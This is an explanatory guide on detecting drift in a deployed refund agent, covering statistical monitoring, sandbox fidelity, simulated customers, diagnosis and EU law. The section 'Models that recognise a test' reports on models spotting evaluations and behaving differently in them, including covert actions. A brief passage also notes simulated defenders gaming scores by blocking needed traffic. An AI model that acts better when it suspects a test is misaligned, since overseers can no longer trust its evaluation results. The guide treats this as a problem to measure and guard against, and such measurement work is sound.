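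The shop can have staff check a small random sample and let a language model estimate the rest. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine the two in this way:

estimated failure rate = (model's rate on the unchecked cases) + (true rate − model's rate on the checked cases)

Suppose the model marks 2.6% of 10,000 refund decisions as wrong. Staff check another 500 and find 16 errors (3.2%), where the model had marked 12 (2.4%). The model's rate was 0.8 points too low in the checked sample, so the estimated error rate is 2.6% + 0.8 points = 3.4%. Because this adjustment corrects the model's bias, a bad model makes the estimate less precise but not systematically too high or too low.

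Zhang and colleagues tested this on a small language model that answered exam-style questions, with one checked answer for every 15 unchecked ones. They began sending harder questions at step 200, and the average error passed the permitted level at step 280. Their method raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for a method that used only the checked answers. The gain was larger with a better labelling model, but never large. They also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, far more than the 5% used above. The shop would still have to check a steady supply of cases by hand.

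### Seasons and customers who adapt

Some shifts recur every year. In December the shop sells more gifts, parcels arrive late and disputes rise. Comparing December with November will therefore raise an alarm every year, so the shop should also compare it with the previous December. It should always compare whole weeks, because weekend customers may differ from weekday ones. If disputes reached 25% of requests last December, the shop can forecast a failure rate of 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 8% = 2.75% and arrange extra staff in advance.

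The requests within a category may also change with the season. Podkopaev and Ramdas give the example of flu: cases rise in winter, but the symptoms can also change as the virus mutates. Similarly, customers may ask different questions about a parcel delayed by a snowstorm than about one that is late in June. The shop can save a sample of December conversations and replay them the following November, which leaves time to fix any problems before December.

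Customers also change what they write in response to the agent. Seegmiller and Preum compared pairs of earlier and later prompts and found that the later ones tended to be longer and more exact about the answer's format, which fits with people learning what the models could do. Shop customers might learn that the agent approves a refund more readily if they mention consumer law. In this way, an update to the agent can cause an input shift weeks later. Replaying old conversations won't predict the shift because those customers were dealing with the old agent.

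The shop can measure part of this effect by giving the new version to a random half of its customers for a few weeks. Both halves have the same season and couriers, so a difference between their requests comes from the agent. The comparison will miss tricks that customers share with each other, since these soon spread to both halves. WATCH's false-alarm guarantee also depends on new requests being independent of one another, which they aren't when customers copy each other.

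### Adding new cases without losing the comparison

Besides its unchanged core, the battery needs new probes to keep up with the traffic. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), a system that compares prompts with a fixed set of examples, handles a similar problem by running its full evaluation on both the old set and the proposed new one before adding any examples. Microsoft goes further and generates new test requests every week to match the latest traffic, which keeps them representative but doesn't by itself provide a fixed point of comparison.

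The shop should add the new probes to the core without removing old ones. If only 400 of the original 600 probes stayed fixed, the minimum detectable change would grow from 2.6 to 3.2 points.

The gift card example suggests how much to add. Requests of a kind that the battery doesn't cover can raise the live failure rate by at most their share of traffic. If the shop is willing to overlook a rise of half a point, it should keep the uncovered share below 0.5%. This leads to a monthly rule:

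1. Label a random sample of live requests and measure the share that matches no probe in the battery.
2. If that share is above 0.5%, write probes for the most common missing kinds until it is below. Add any kind that could do serious harm, however rare it is.
3. Base the new probes on real messages, with personal details replaced. When Levit and colleagues told a language model which signs to look for, it could tell synthetic requests from real ones 65% of the time, mainly because real users make typos, switch languages and leave things unsaid.
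4. Run the new probes on the current agent and, if it is still available, on the release version. These results are the baseline for the new probes.
5. Use only the core to measure drift since release. To estimate the live failure rate, use all the probes and weight each category by its current share of traffic.
6. Remove an added probe only if its kind of request has been absent for a full year, so that the Christmas cases survive the summer. Never remove a core probe just because the agent always passes it.

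## How well sandbox results predict live behaviour

A battery that matches current requests can still give the wrong answer, because in the sandbox the agent deals with imitation customers, tools and payments. The main danger is a *false clearance*, a pass in the sandbox for behaviour that fails in live operation. The risk of one is

FCR = Pr(fails live | passes in the sandbox)

An agent can have the same failure rate in the sandbox and in live use, yet fail live on cases it passed in the sandbox. Suppose it gets 10 of 100 disputes wrong in the sandbox and 10 of the same 100 wrong in live use. If they are the same ten, every dispute it passed in the sandbox also passes live. If none of them overlap, 10 of the 90 sandbox passes (11%) are false clearances.

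### Lights that passed too early

In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a simulator's results matched those in a real home. They gave the same commands to SimuHome, a simulator for testing smart-home agents, and to real lights run by home-automation software, and used a camera to observe the lights. Before each session, they checked that the camera could distinguish a lamp that was on from one that was off. When it couldn't, as happened at dusk and in midday light, they discarded the session instead of counting it as agreement.

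SimuHome passed all 240 trials in the main light test. How many of those trials failed on the real devices depended on what the researchers checked.

| What they checked | Failures among 240 simulator passes |
|---|---|
| Whether the command had reported completion | 240 |
| Whether the software reported the new state | 20 |
| Whether the camera saw the new state | 42 |
| Whether the light was right once everything had settled | 0 |

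The camera showed lamps still glowing a fraction of a second after the agent sent the command to switch them off. That delay is harmless, but in the shop it can also be unclear when an action is complete. The payment tool can report a refund as successful, the ledger can show it an instant later, and the money can reach the customer's account after three days, unless the bank rejects it. Each refund probe should therefore specify which of these events it checks and when.

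Zhan and colleagues also tried to predict false clearances. They grouped their early trials by what they had checked, whether the command was "on" or "off", and how the command reached the lamp. If k of a group's n sandbox passes had failed on physical devices, they estimated its risk as (k + ½)/(n + 1). They then tested these estimates, unchanged, on 132 new trials in which a door sensor controlled a lamp, a combination they had never measured on physical devices. The passes in these trials came from the home's real software with virtual devices attached, not from SimuHome. The estimates beat a cruder forecast that ignored which property was being checked in all eleven sessions. But in seven of the eight sessions where the researchers controlled the daylight with curtains, a forecast based simply on each device's usual delays beat the estimates. For a stable system, a log of how long each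 live tool takes may be the most useful predictor an operator can keep.

On 160 stored cases, a second simulator agreed with SimuHome every time both gave a verdict, so it added no information and missed the same problems. The shop would learn little from running a second sandbox built on similar assumptions.

The failure rates don't carry over to other homes and offices either, so an operator has to measure the risk on its own system. At two more sites, Zhan and colleagues found no false clearances in 200 trials, though the cameras there could not resolve anything faster than a second. They credit the software at those sites, which reported a change only after the device had confirmed it.

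### Simulated customers

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared simulated customers with people on τ-bench, a set of 165 customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. A language model normally plays the customer. The researchers kept the agent and the tasks the same while 451 people, and then 31 different models, played the customer. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

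The simulated customers made the agent's job easier. Only 1% of the messages GPT-4o wrote as a customer were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. Simulated customers tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, where a person might write only that they need help with a return. When something went wrong, the simulated customers politely tried another approach, while people complained.

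More capable models were not reliably better at simulating customers, and prompting didn't fix the problem. When Zhou and colleagues told a model how real customers behave, it acted more like a human in some ways, but its *calibration error* grew from 0.18 to 0.29. They calculate this error by grouping tasks by difficulty, measuring the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers in each group, and averaging the gaps.

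Separate groups of people differed from one another by 0.081 on this measure, and GPT-4o scored 0.096. It therefore predicted the agent's success nearly as well as another group of people would have, even though it wrote very unlike a customer. This result is more encouraging than the paper's conclusion. The shop should judge its simulated customer by outcomes before tone. However, the people in the study were paid volunteers acting out a script, and a customer who has lost £200 may behave differently from both them and GPT-4o.

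Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 τ-bench retail tasks, chosen so that the agent's average success rate with simulated customers was 50%. The average with American participants was close to that, at 45.2%, but there were larger errors in both directions on particular groups of tasks. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of people, and on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with 39.0%. Some of the gap on the hardest tasks is probably an artefact of how they were selected. The researchers picked them because the agent had failed all five simulated attempts, but an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task would fail five times in a row about a third of the time.

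Seshadri and colleagues also found that the agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation was less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with a calibration error of 20.3 points, compared with 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English. A shop that tested only with simulated customers could miss worse service for some of its customers.

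Researchers building better simulated users disagree about what "better" means. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that assistants do much worse with a user model that Naous and colleagues trained on real conversations, and takes this as a sign that cooperative simulators hide weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues also saw lower success with a model of this kind, but they blamed the simulator, which sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. A lower success rate therefore doesn't prove that a simulator is realistic. *MIMESIS* (2026) presents a small trained simulator with a calibration error of 0.069 on τ-bench, compared with 0.188 for GPT-5.5. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) also checks whether the same kinds of failure occur as with human users. In its tests with one underlying model, a plain simulator without a persona came closest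 to the human success rate of 61%, but a similar success rate doesn't show which conversations failed.

*AppWorld-UL* (2026) is more reassuring, since its reviewers found only 4 faulty replies among 312 from a simulated user. But they checked whether a person could plausibly have replied that way, which is an easier standard to meet than matching what people do.

A simulator that is too easy on both versions of an agent has a limited effect on drift tests, because much of the bias cancels when the versions are compared. The problem is greater when an update changes behaviour that the simulator never tests. For example, the old agent might ask for a missing order number while the new one guesses it. If simulated customers always supply the number, both versions pass. A simulator can also bias the results towards one version. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes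 a simulated user that researchers had altered to give one agent kinder feedback. The alteration changed the agents' scores and ranks, but three existing sets of checks all failed to detect it.

The shop can take opening messages from real conversations, have the simulated customer withhold details until the agent asks, and include impatient and mistaken customers. Zhou and colleagues advise having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the conclusions hold.

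### Simulated tools and their consequences

In *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues use a scheme from robotics to divide the mismatch between sandbox and live conditions into four parts: what the agent observes, what it can do, what happens after it acts, and what counts as success. The mock payment service described earlier is unrealistic in the third respect because it responds instantly. A sandbox that scores only whether the refund was correct falls short in the fourth, since an agent could make forty paid tool calls to reach the correct refund and still pass.

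Their best evidence concerns what the agent observes. It comes from a study they cite, in which users wrote in different languages while the tools expected English values. GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% with English requests to 28.5% with Chinese ones, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but then filled in a value in the user's language. At the shop, the agent might search for a coat in "azul" when the database lists the colour only as "blue". A sandbox with only English-speaking customers would not reveal this error.

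Liu and colleagues recommend randomising the simulated world, with varying timeouts, incomplete replies and confusingly similar tools. They propose this as an agenda and don't test it. The shop could measure how often its live payment service times out and set the mock service to time out at the same rate. For drift testing, it should fix the random seed so that both versions of the agent are tested with the same faults.

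Robotics has more data on whether simulated consequences lead to the right conclusions, although Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) say in *When the World Is the Test Suite* that researchers rarely measure whether each pass in a simulator transfers to the machine. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) ranks five models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The models did matching tasks in three simulators and on a real robot, with 1,115 attempts on the real robot. The average rank correlations between the simulators and the real robot were 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

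VLA-Arena's average correlation of 0.58 makes it look more reliable than it is. It reproduced the real order exactly when the researchers reworded the instructions, but its correlation was zero when they changed the lighting and image quality. With only five models, a random order would reach 0.7 or better about 12% of the time. REALM, the most faithful simulator, was also the only one in which the most and least damaging changes were the same as in reality. The shop can make a similar check by comparing the requests that cause the most trouble in the sandbox with those that cause the most trouble with customers.

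Light fine-tuning on data from REALM raised its correlation from 0.70 to 0.875. A shop has to adapt the sandbox rather than the agent, because an agent fine-tuned to suit the sandbox would no longer be the one its customers use.

### State that builds up over long use

Resetting the sandbox before every probe makes results comparable, but live systems don't get reset. There is little direct evidence on how much this difference matters over months of use. Zhan and colleagues recorded two small examples of a home's records not matching its devices. When someone switched on a television by other means, the home's software kept reporting the old state for at least about 160 seconds in the two cleanest measurements. In the other example, 20 cycles of a door sensor left 85 events in the log, although one opening and one closing per cycle would have left 40. A simulator that starts every run with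 records that match the devices shows neither fault.

In the shop's case, the accumulated state might be a customer record with three half-finished returns, or a memory full of notes from old disputes. The shop can run the same probes from the clean starting state and from a recent copy of live data, with customers' details replaced. If the agent fails 2% of probes from the clean state and 5% from the copy, the difference comes from the accumulated state, apart from chance variation. The shop should save each copy it uses so that it can test later versions of the agent from the same state.

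A copy contains only the mess that earlier versions left behind, so it can't show what a new version will add. To test that, the shop could let the new agent work through a simulated month of conversations without a reset, then run the battery. This takes longer, and a single early accident can affect everything after it, so one run is weak evidence of drift. Several runs with different random seeds would show how much the outcome varies.

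### Attackers, ordinary users and other agents

Researchers in autonomous cyber defence train programs to defend computer networks, usually by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 25 specialists in November 2025. A simulated network typically contains a defender, an attacker and sometimes ordinary users, and the specialists argue that what the results mean depends largely on the attacker and the users.

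If the simulated attacker follows a simple fixed script, the defender learns to beat that script. If the simulation has no ordinary users, the defender can protect the network by blocking traffic that people need, without penalty. Some simulators also show the defender directly which machines the attacker has taken over, which no real monitoring tool can do reliably.

In an experiment in *The MAL Simulator* (2026), defenders did significantly worse against an attacker that was itself trained by reinforcement learning than their results against scripted attackers suggested. The experiment was run entirely in simulation, so it shows that the choice of attacker affects the score but doesn't show how the defenders would perform against a real intruder.

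One remedy is to run real software on virtual machines instead of simulating it. *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence* (2026) describes GHOSTS, a system whose artificial office workers use real applications, so their network traffic has realistic timing and content. This costs more to build and run. Hicks and colleagues mention a British programme that moved a defender from a simulator to a far more realistic system with some success, but this took a lot of engineering.

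The shop's attackers are fraudsters, and its ordinary users are honest customers with odd requests. In a sandbox full of fraudsters, an agent would score well by refusing everyone. Realistic fraudsters also adapt, which is a more awkward problem. If the shop uses a simulated fraudster that learns, an unchanged agent's failure rate can rise because the fraudster has improved. The shop should measure drift with frozen fraudsters and use a learning one separately to look for new weaknesses. When the learning one finds a trick that works, the shop can freeze a copy and add it to the battery.

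A sandbox can also miss failures that depend on timing. Many cyber simulators make the parties take turns, whereas attackers, users and defenders on a real network act at once. The shop might have one copy of its agent answering chat and another answering email, and a customer might ask both for a refund. In a sandbox that runs the agents in turn, the email agent sees that the chat agent has already refunded the order. In live operation, both may read the order before either has paid, and the customer gets the money twice. To catch this, the shop has to run both agents at the same time and vary the delays between them. The same test is needed if customers begin to send their own shopping agents.

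### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it by having a model sort transcripts into tests and real use, and by searching written reasoning for signs that the model suspects a test. OpenAI used both methods to check its replays.

Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could distinguish test transcripts from real-use transcripts at rates well above chance, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). *EvalDetectBench* (2026) updates the method for newer models. It also compares results when the real-use transcripts come from one model and from a mixture of models. This is a sensible precaution because a judge may otherwise be recognising a model's writing style rather than a test.

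How often models mention, unprompted, that they may be in a test varies a great deal. *EvalDetectBench* lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models that have reasoned unprompted about being in an alignment test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such remarks extremely rare in its own environments. However, its researchers could read only part of most models' reasoning, and a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

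It is less clear whether recognising a test changes how a model behaves. The evidence that it does includes both experiments and correlations. When Schoen and colleagues inserted or removed models' reasoning about being tested, the rate of covert actions changed. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Aranguri and Bloom found that voicing awareness of a test made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on a safety benchmark. Abdelnabi and Salem changed models' awareness directly, and the effects varied in size and direction between models.

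Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted remarks about testing into models' reasoning and found little effect on the answers of several openly available models. In Kaplan's drift experiments, the probes that looked most like tests showed no less drift than the others, though he says this doesn't rule out that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Both results concern particular models, and inserting remarks can't show what a model does when it recognises a test without saying so in its reasoning.

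So an operator can't tell in advance whether a model's awareness of being tested will spoil its tests. Repeated testing carries an extra risk, because an update may change that awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that the open model OLMo-3 almost never remarked on being tested after its initial training, did so more often after fine-tuning on example answers, less often during training on preferences, and more often again with reinforcement learning.

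A short calculation shows what this could do to a comparison. Let a be the share of probes that the model recognises, u its failure rate when it suspects nothing, and w its failure rate when it does. The sandbox then measures

a × w + (1 − a) × u

Suppose a system fails on 8% of the probes it doesn't recognise as tests (u) and 2% of those it does (w). If the old version recognises half the probes, its measured failure rate is 5%. If an update raises recognition to 90%, the measured rate falls to 2.6%, even though customers see no improvement.

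Besides basing its probes on real messages, the shop can mix sandbox and live transcripts after each major update, remove obvious labels and ask the new model to sort them. If the new model sorts them much better than the old one did, the shop should trust an apparent improvement less. It can also rewrite a sample of probes to look more natural and see whether the failure rate changes. Another method requires access to the model's internal workings, which an operator that rents its model doesn't have. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users.

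### Calibrating the sandbox with paired live results

The shop can correct for many of these mismatches without knowing their causes. It takes a random sample of live disputes for which it has established the right answer, runs the same disputes in the sandbox, and calculates

estimated live failure rate = (sandbox rate on many cases) + (average of live result − sandbox result on the paired cases)

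where a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0. This is the correction that the shop applied earlier to a language model's grading, with the sandbox in the grader's place. If the agent fails 10% of 5,000 sandbox disputes, and 11 of 100 paired disputes live but only 9 of them in the sandbox, the estimate is 10% + 2 points = 12%.

How much the sandbox helps depends on the correlation ρ between the paired results. With the same failure rate p in both places, n pairs and N separate sandbox cases, the standard error is

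SE = √[2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)/n + p(1 − p)/N]

With p = 10%, the 100 live cases alone would give a standard error of 3.0 percentage points. The table shows the effect of adding 5,000 sandbox cases.

| Correlation | Live failures that also fail in the sandbox | False-clearance risk | Standard error, full weight | Standard error, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 91% | 1% | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |
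| 0.6 | 64% | 4% | 2.7 points | 2.4 points |
| 0.3 | 37% | 7% | 3.6 points | 2.9 points |
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 4.3 points | 3.0 points |

At a correlation of 0.3, adding the sandbox results makes the estimate worse, because each paired difference contains the noise of two weakly related results. In this case, the sandbox improves the estimate only when the correlation is above 0.51. The shop can avoid this problem by multiplying every sandbox result by a weight in both parts of the formula. The best weight here is ρ/(1 + n/N), or about 0.29 at a correlation of 0.3. With that weight, the sandbox improves the estimate only slightly.

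Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tried this approach, which they call SureSim, on a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items and similar objects. They paired 60 real results with simulated ones and added hundreds of further simulations. When the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.72, the confidence interval became 14% narrower, which saved more than a quarter of the real trials. The saving was over a fifth at a correlation of 0.59, and there was none at about −0.05. These savings are useful when a person has to reset the robot by hand each time, but most of the real trials are still needed. Past a certain point, more simulations did not narrow the interval further, because its width then depended almost entirely on the 60 pairs.

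The correlation fell from 0.59 to −0.05 when Badithela and colleagues left out one of four starting positions, although the robot, its controller and the simulator stayed the same. That position was difficult both in simulation and in reality, so including it produced a correlation even though the simulator didn't predict which real attempts would fail from the other three. Pooling routine and disputed requests could mislead the shop in the same way, since disputes are harder both live and in almost any sandbox. It should calculate the correlation separately for each kind of request.

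An accurate sandbox can still show a low correlation with live results. If the agent had the same 10% chance of failing every dispute, the results of two runs would be uncorrelated even if the sandbox copied live operation perfectly. Badithela and colleagues reduced this random variation by averaging 20 simulated attempts, from slightly different positions, for each real one. The shop can likewise run each paired dispute several times and average the results. Averaging also lowers the correlation the shop needs to break even.

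Small samples can make an estimate look more precise than it is. At a correlation of 0.9, on average fewer than two of 100 pairs will differ, and about one time in six none will. When none do, the usual calculation treats the correction as exactly zero and gives a standard error of 0.4 points, which is much too small. SureSim uses intervals that remain valid with few trials, and the shop should do the same.

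Like the fidelity check, the correction applies only to the version of the agent the shop measured, so the shop needs live results from the new version after a substantial update.

### Getting live results from a new version

In a *shadow run*, the new agent receives copies of live requests while the old one continues to answer customers. The shop compares the two sets of responses, and the new agent's mistakes don't reach customers. Both agents get the same messages and order records at the same time, so the shop doesn't have to reconstruct old data. The shop must block any tool that changes something, because the new agent could otherwise issue real refunds.

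Shadow runs have small drawbacks for customers. A second system, perhaps from a different provider, reads their messages, and replies may slow down if both agents share the same servers. The larger drawback, which replay shares, is that shadow runs fairly test only the new agent's next response. Testers can't tell whether the agent would have calmed an angry customer or paid twice after a timeout.

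A *limited release* to a small random group, like OpenAI's A/B test, does show this, but some of those customers will experience extra failures. By the same calculation as in earlier sections, detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1.7% to 3.1% takes about 1,870 conversations with each version. The new agent would cause about 26 extra failures in those conversations, compared with about 735 before detection if the shop released it to everyone and relied on the weekly battery. With 10,000 conversations a day, giving the new agent to 5% of customers would supply enough conversations in under four days, although the shop might wait weeks to learn which refunds were wrong.

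Those 26 failures unfairly affect customers who didn't agree to take part. If the agent handles some dialects badly, a 5% sample may also contain too few speakers of those dialects to reveal the problem. The shop can reduce the harm by having staff approve each refund or refusal before it takes effect. The customer waits longer, but the shop still records what the agent would have done.

A limited release is the wrong way to test for rare, serious failures. Even if none of 1,870 customers has their address revealed to a stranger, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 620. Any failure the release did detect would already have exposed a real customer. The shop should test that behaviour in the sandbox, with invented customers, and put a hard block on the tool that reads other people's records.

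## Finding the cause, acting on it and keeping records

An alarm shows that a test result has changed. The change may come from chance, the grader, the sandbox, the agent or its customers, and each cause needs a different remedy.

### From an alarm to a cause

Suppose the agent fails 22% of its disputed probes in June, up from 8% at release. The shop runs the quickest checks first, because they may make a detailed investigation of the agent unnecessary.

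1. Repeat the run with the same probes and settings. If the rise disappears, the likely cause is chance or a passing fault on the provider's servers.
2. Check the grader and the sandbox. The current grader should rescore January's saved transcripts, a person should read some of the new failures, and the sandbox should pass its checklist.
3. Run the release version again today. If it still fails 8%, the agent has changed. If not, the cause is probably something that both versions share.
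4. Exchange one component at a time between the two versions, such as the model, the prompt or the refund document, and run the disputed probes after each exchange.

The last step can mislead a shop that exchanges components in only one direction. Suppose that the shop has adopted a new model and a new prompt since January, and the four possible combinations fail these shares of disputes:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
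|---|---|---|
| Old model | 8% | 10% |
| New model | 9% | 22% |

If the shop puts each new component separately into the old agent, the new prompt adds two points and the new model adds one, so both look harmless. If it puts each old component separately back into the new agent, the old prompt removes 13 points and the old model removes 12. The fault comes from combining the two changes, so undoing either would remove most of it. OpenAI suspected that its flattering update also went wrong through a combination of changes.

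Five changed components give 32 combinations, but exchanging each component once in each direction takes only ten runs. If the shop made its changes one after another and saved every version, it can test the middle version and then keep halving the range that contains the fault. This finds one bad change among 16 in four comparisons, if a single change caused most of the rise.

These runs can be small, because about 100 independent disputed probes per version give an 80% chance of detecting a change from 8% to 22%. The probes should be new, not the ones that failed in June. Some of those failed by chance and will pass next time whatever the shop swaps, which would make every swap look like a fix.

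An operator that rents its model can't swap out the parts the provider controls to see which one caused a change. Chishti and colleagues point out that an unexplained change could come from new weights, a new safety policy, different serving software or ordinary randomness. Repeated runs can rule out randomness, but telling the other three apart usually requires information from the provider. The operator should send the provider the times of the affected requests and ask what changed.

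### Separating the agent from its traffic

The test battery measures changes in the agent's behaviour, but those changes don't explain the whole rise in live failures. In the refund example, the replays showed that the new traffic alone would have raised the failure rate from 1.7% to 3.1%, as would the new agent alone. Together they raised it to 7.3%. Of that rise of 5.6 percentage points, 1.4 came from the new traffic alone, 1.4 from the new agent alone and 2.8 from the interaction between them.

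| Source of the rise | Calculation | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| More disputes, with the old response policy | 0.2 × (8 − 1) | 1.4 |
| A worse response policy, with the old traffic | 0.1 × (22 − 8) | 1.4 |
| The worse policy applied to the additional disputes | 0.2 × (22 − 8) | 2.8 |
| Total | | 5.6 |

Methods that divide the combined part between the two causes, like the shared mix of requests described at the start, depend on which convention is chosen. The shop can avoid this choice by asking how much each remedy would lower the current failure rate. Rolling the agent back would lower it from 7.3% to 3.1%, a reduction of 4.2 points. Getting the courier to stop losing parcels would also lower it by 4.2 points. The two reductions add up to more than the whole rise because either remedy would remove the combined part.

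The combined part is also the hardest to measure, because its error includes the errors of all four rates. With 1,000 independent replays per rate, the 95% interval around the 2.8 points is about 0.4 to 5.2.

### When the old model has gone

If the provider has withdrawn January's model, the shop can't rerun the release version or measure how it would have handled June's requests. It can estimate the missing rate by reweighting January's saved results to match June's traffic. But if June's disputes are harder than January's, the estimate will be too low, and the shop will wrongly attribute the effect of the harder disputes to the agent.

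The shop also can't tell from saved results whether the sandbox has changed. To check, it can keep a control, such as a small open model stored on its own machines, and run it through the same sandbox and grader every month. The control's weights never change, so a lasting change in its score suggests that the test set-up has changed. The control doesn't reveal faults on the provider's servers.

Another method links versions in a chain. If the shop compared January's version with March's while both were available, and later compared March's with June's, it can add the two differences to estimate the change from January to June. The errors accumulate, though. In the earlier example, with 600 probes in each run, the standard error is about 0.94 points for a single difference and about 1.3 points for the sum of two.

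To make this easier, the shop should run the old version several times on the battery and on recent conversations once the provider announces a retirement date, and keep the full transcripts. The shop can score those transcripts with a future grader, but it can't run new probes after the model is retired. If it missed that chance, it may have to record the cause as unknown and judge the current agent by a fixed standard, such as failing at most 10% of disputes.

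### Choosing a response

*Rolling back* is usually the fastest remedy if the old version still exists. It restores an agent whose results are known, but its known faults return too, and any notes the new version wrote into customers' memories stay there unless the shop removes them. The shop should test the old version on current conversations first, since it may do worse now than it did in January.

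*Repairing* the agent keeps the improvements that came with the update. Chishti and colleagues suggest adapting the prompt or revising the workflow, with a fallback system if necessary, and then validating the result. A repaired agent is a new version, so it needs the whole battery of tests. The shop should also write the repair using half of the failed disputes and test it on the other half. Otherwise the repair may only teach the agent to pass the cases that revealed the fault.

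The shop can also *restrict* what the agent does while it looks for a cause. If staff take over every dispute, the agent's mistakes fall to 0.7% of all requests, though staff make mistakes too. At 10,000 requests a day, staff would have to handle 3,000 conversations, so it may be more practical for them to take over only some disputes, perhaps those with photographs. Once the agent no longer handles disputes, live traffic can't show whether a repair has worked, so the shop depends on the sandbox to decide when to lift the restriction.

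Finally, the shop can *accept* the change and set a new baseline. This makes sense if the change is wanted or harmless, or if every remedy would do more damage than the change itself. A named person should write down the reason, and the shop should keep using the original baseline alongside the new one.

Whatever it chooses, the shop should then run the affected probes again. If a rollback doesn't lower the failure rate, the diagnosis was wrong.

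### Thresholds to set in advance

It is tempting to explain away an alarm that arrives the week before a big sale, so the shop should decide beforehand which results lead to which actions. Participants in the workshops behind Rao and colleagues' report wanted such "deviation thresholds", and one complained that it was unclear what the plan was once somebody had detected an anomaly. Chishti and colleagues leave open how to match thresholds to risk and how to allow for statistical uncertainty. The shop could do both with rules like these, where the figures are only examples:

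| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| The agent reveals another customer's address, even once | Disable the tool that reads customer records immediately |
| Significant rise in failed disputes, with the whole 95% interval above 3 points | Restrict or roll back the same day, then look for the cause |
| Significant rise, with an interval that includes 3 points | Run more probes within two days, while staff approve large refunds |
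| Significant rise, with the whole interval below 3 points | Record it and repair it in the next planned update |

A rise from 8% to 22%, measured on 100 disputed probes in each run, has an interval of 4.3 to 23.7 percentage points and calls for action the same day. The rules should also name who may switch the agent off at night or on weekends.

### The cost of a wrong decision

If the shop waits and the change is real, customers and the shop suffer more failures. If it acts on a false alarm, it pays for extra staff or loses a good update. Let q be the probability that the change is real, H the daily harm, d the number of days that an investigation takes, and C the cost of acting now. If acting stops the harm, the shop should act before it investigates when

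q × H × d > C

After a single alarm, the probability q that the agent has really got worse is lower than many people would guess. Suppose that the agent gets worse in one week out of 20, and that the weekly test has 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. In 2,000 weeks there would be 100 real changes, which would produce 80 correct alarms, and 1,900 weeks without a change, which would produce 95 false alarms. Only 46% of the alarms would be correct. If an independent repeat of the test also raises an alarm, the probability of a real change rises to 93%.

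Suppose each wrongly approved refund costs £40. At 10,000 requests a day, the earlier rise in the failure rate from 1.7% to 3.1% adds 140 failures, which cost £5,600 a day, or £16,800 over a three-day investigation. If a temporary restriction costs £4,000, it is worth imposing whenever q exceeds 24%, so the first alarm is enough to justify it. A shop with 100 requests a day would lose only £168 over the same three days, so it should investigate first.

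The calculation will be unreliable if the costs used in it are incomplete or wrong. A shop that counts wrongly approved refunds but ignores wrongly refused ones will keep choosing the stricter agent, because customers bear the losses from its mistakes. Some harms can't sensibly be priced, so the rule on addresses in the table applies without a calculation.

### What the law requires

As of October 2026, the EU's AI Act contains the most general binding duty to monitor AI systems after release. Article 72, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, applies to providers of high-risk systems, which include some systems used in biometrics and the administration of justice. A provider is a company that develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The shop could therefore be the provider of its own refund agent, but the agent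 is probably not high-risk.

Providers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to judge whether it still meets the Act's requirements. They must work from a written plan and, where relevant, examine how the system interacts with other AI systems. The Act defines this monitoring as collecting and reviewing experience from the system's use. Sandbox tests could help interpret that experience, but Article 72 doesn't require them, and a provider with only sandbox results would probably not comply.

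The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed its main rules for high-risk systems. According to the text published by the Council of the European Union (2026), these rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the safety laws in Annex I. The amendment doesn't list Article 72 among the postponed provisions, and Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* counts the monitoring duties as in force since 2 August 2026. But the postponed rules include the classification of systems as high-risk and the requirements that the monitoring has to check, so Article 72 seems to have little practical effect before December 2027.

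The Commission also no longer has to issue a binding template for the monitoring plan. It has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance that includes a voluntary template.

If a system is already on the market when the Act's main rules start to apply, the Act covers it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A large update could therefore bring an old system under the Act, so its provider has a legal reason to keep a dated record of changes.

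### Codes, guidance and promises

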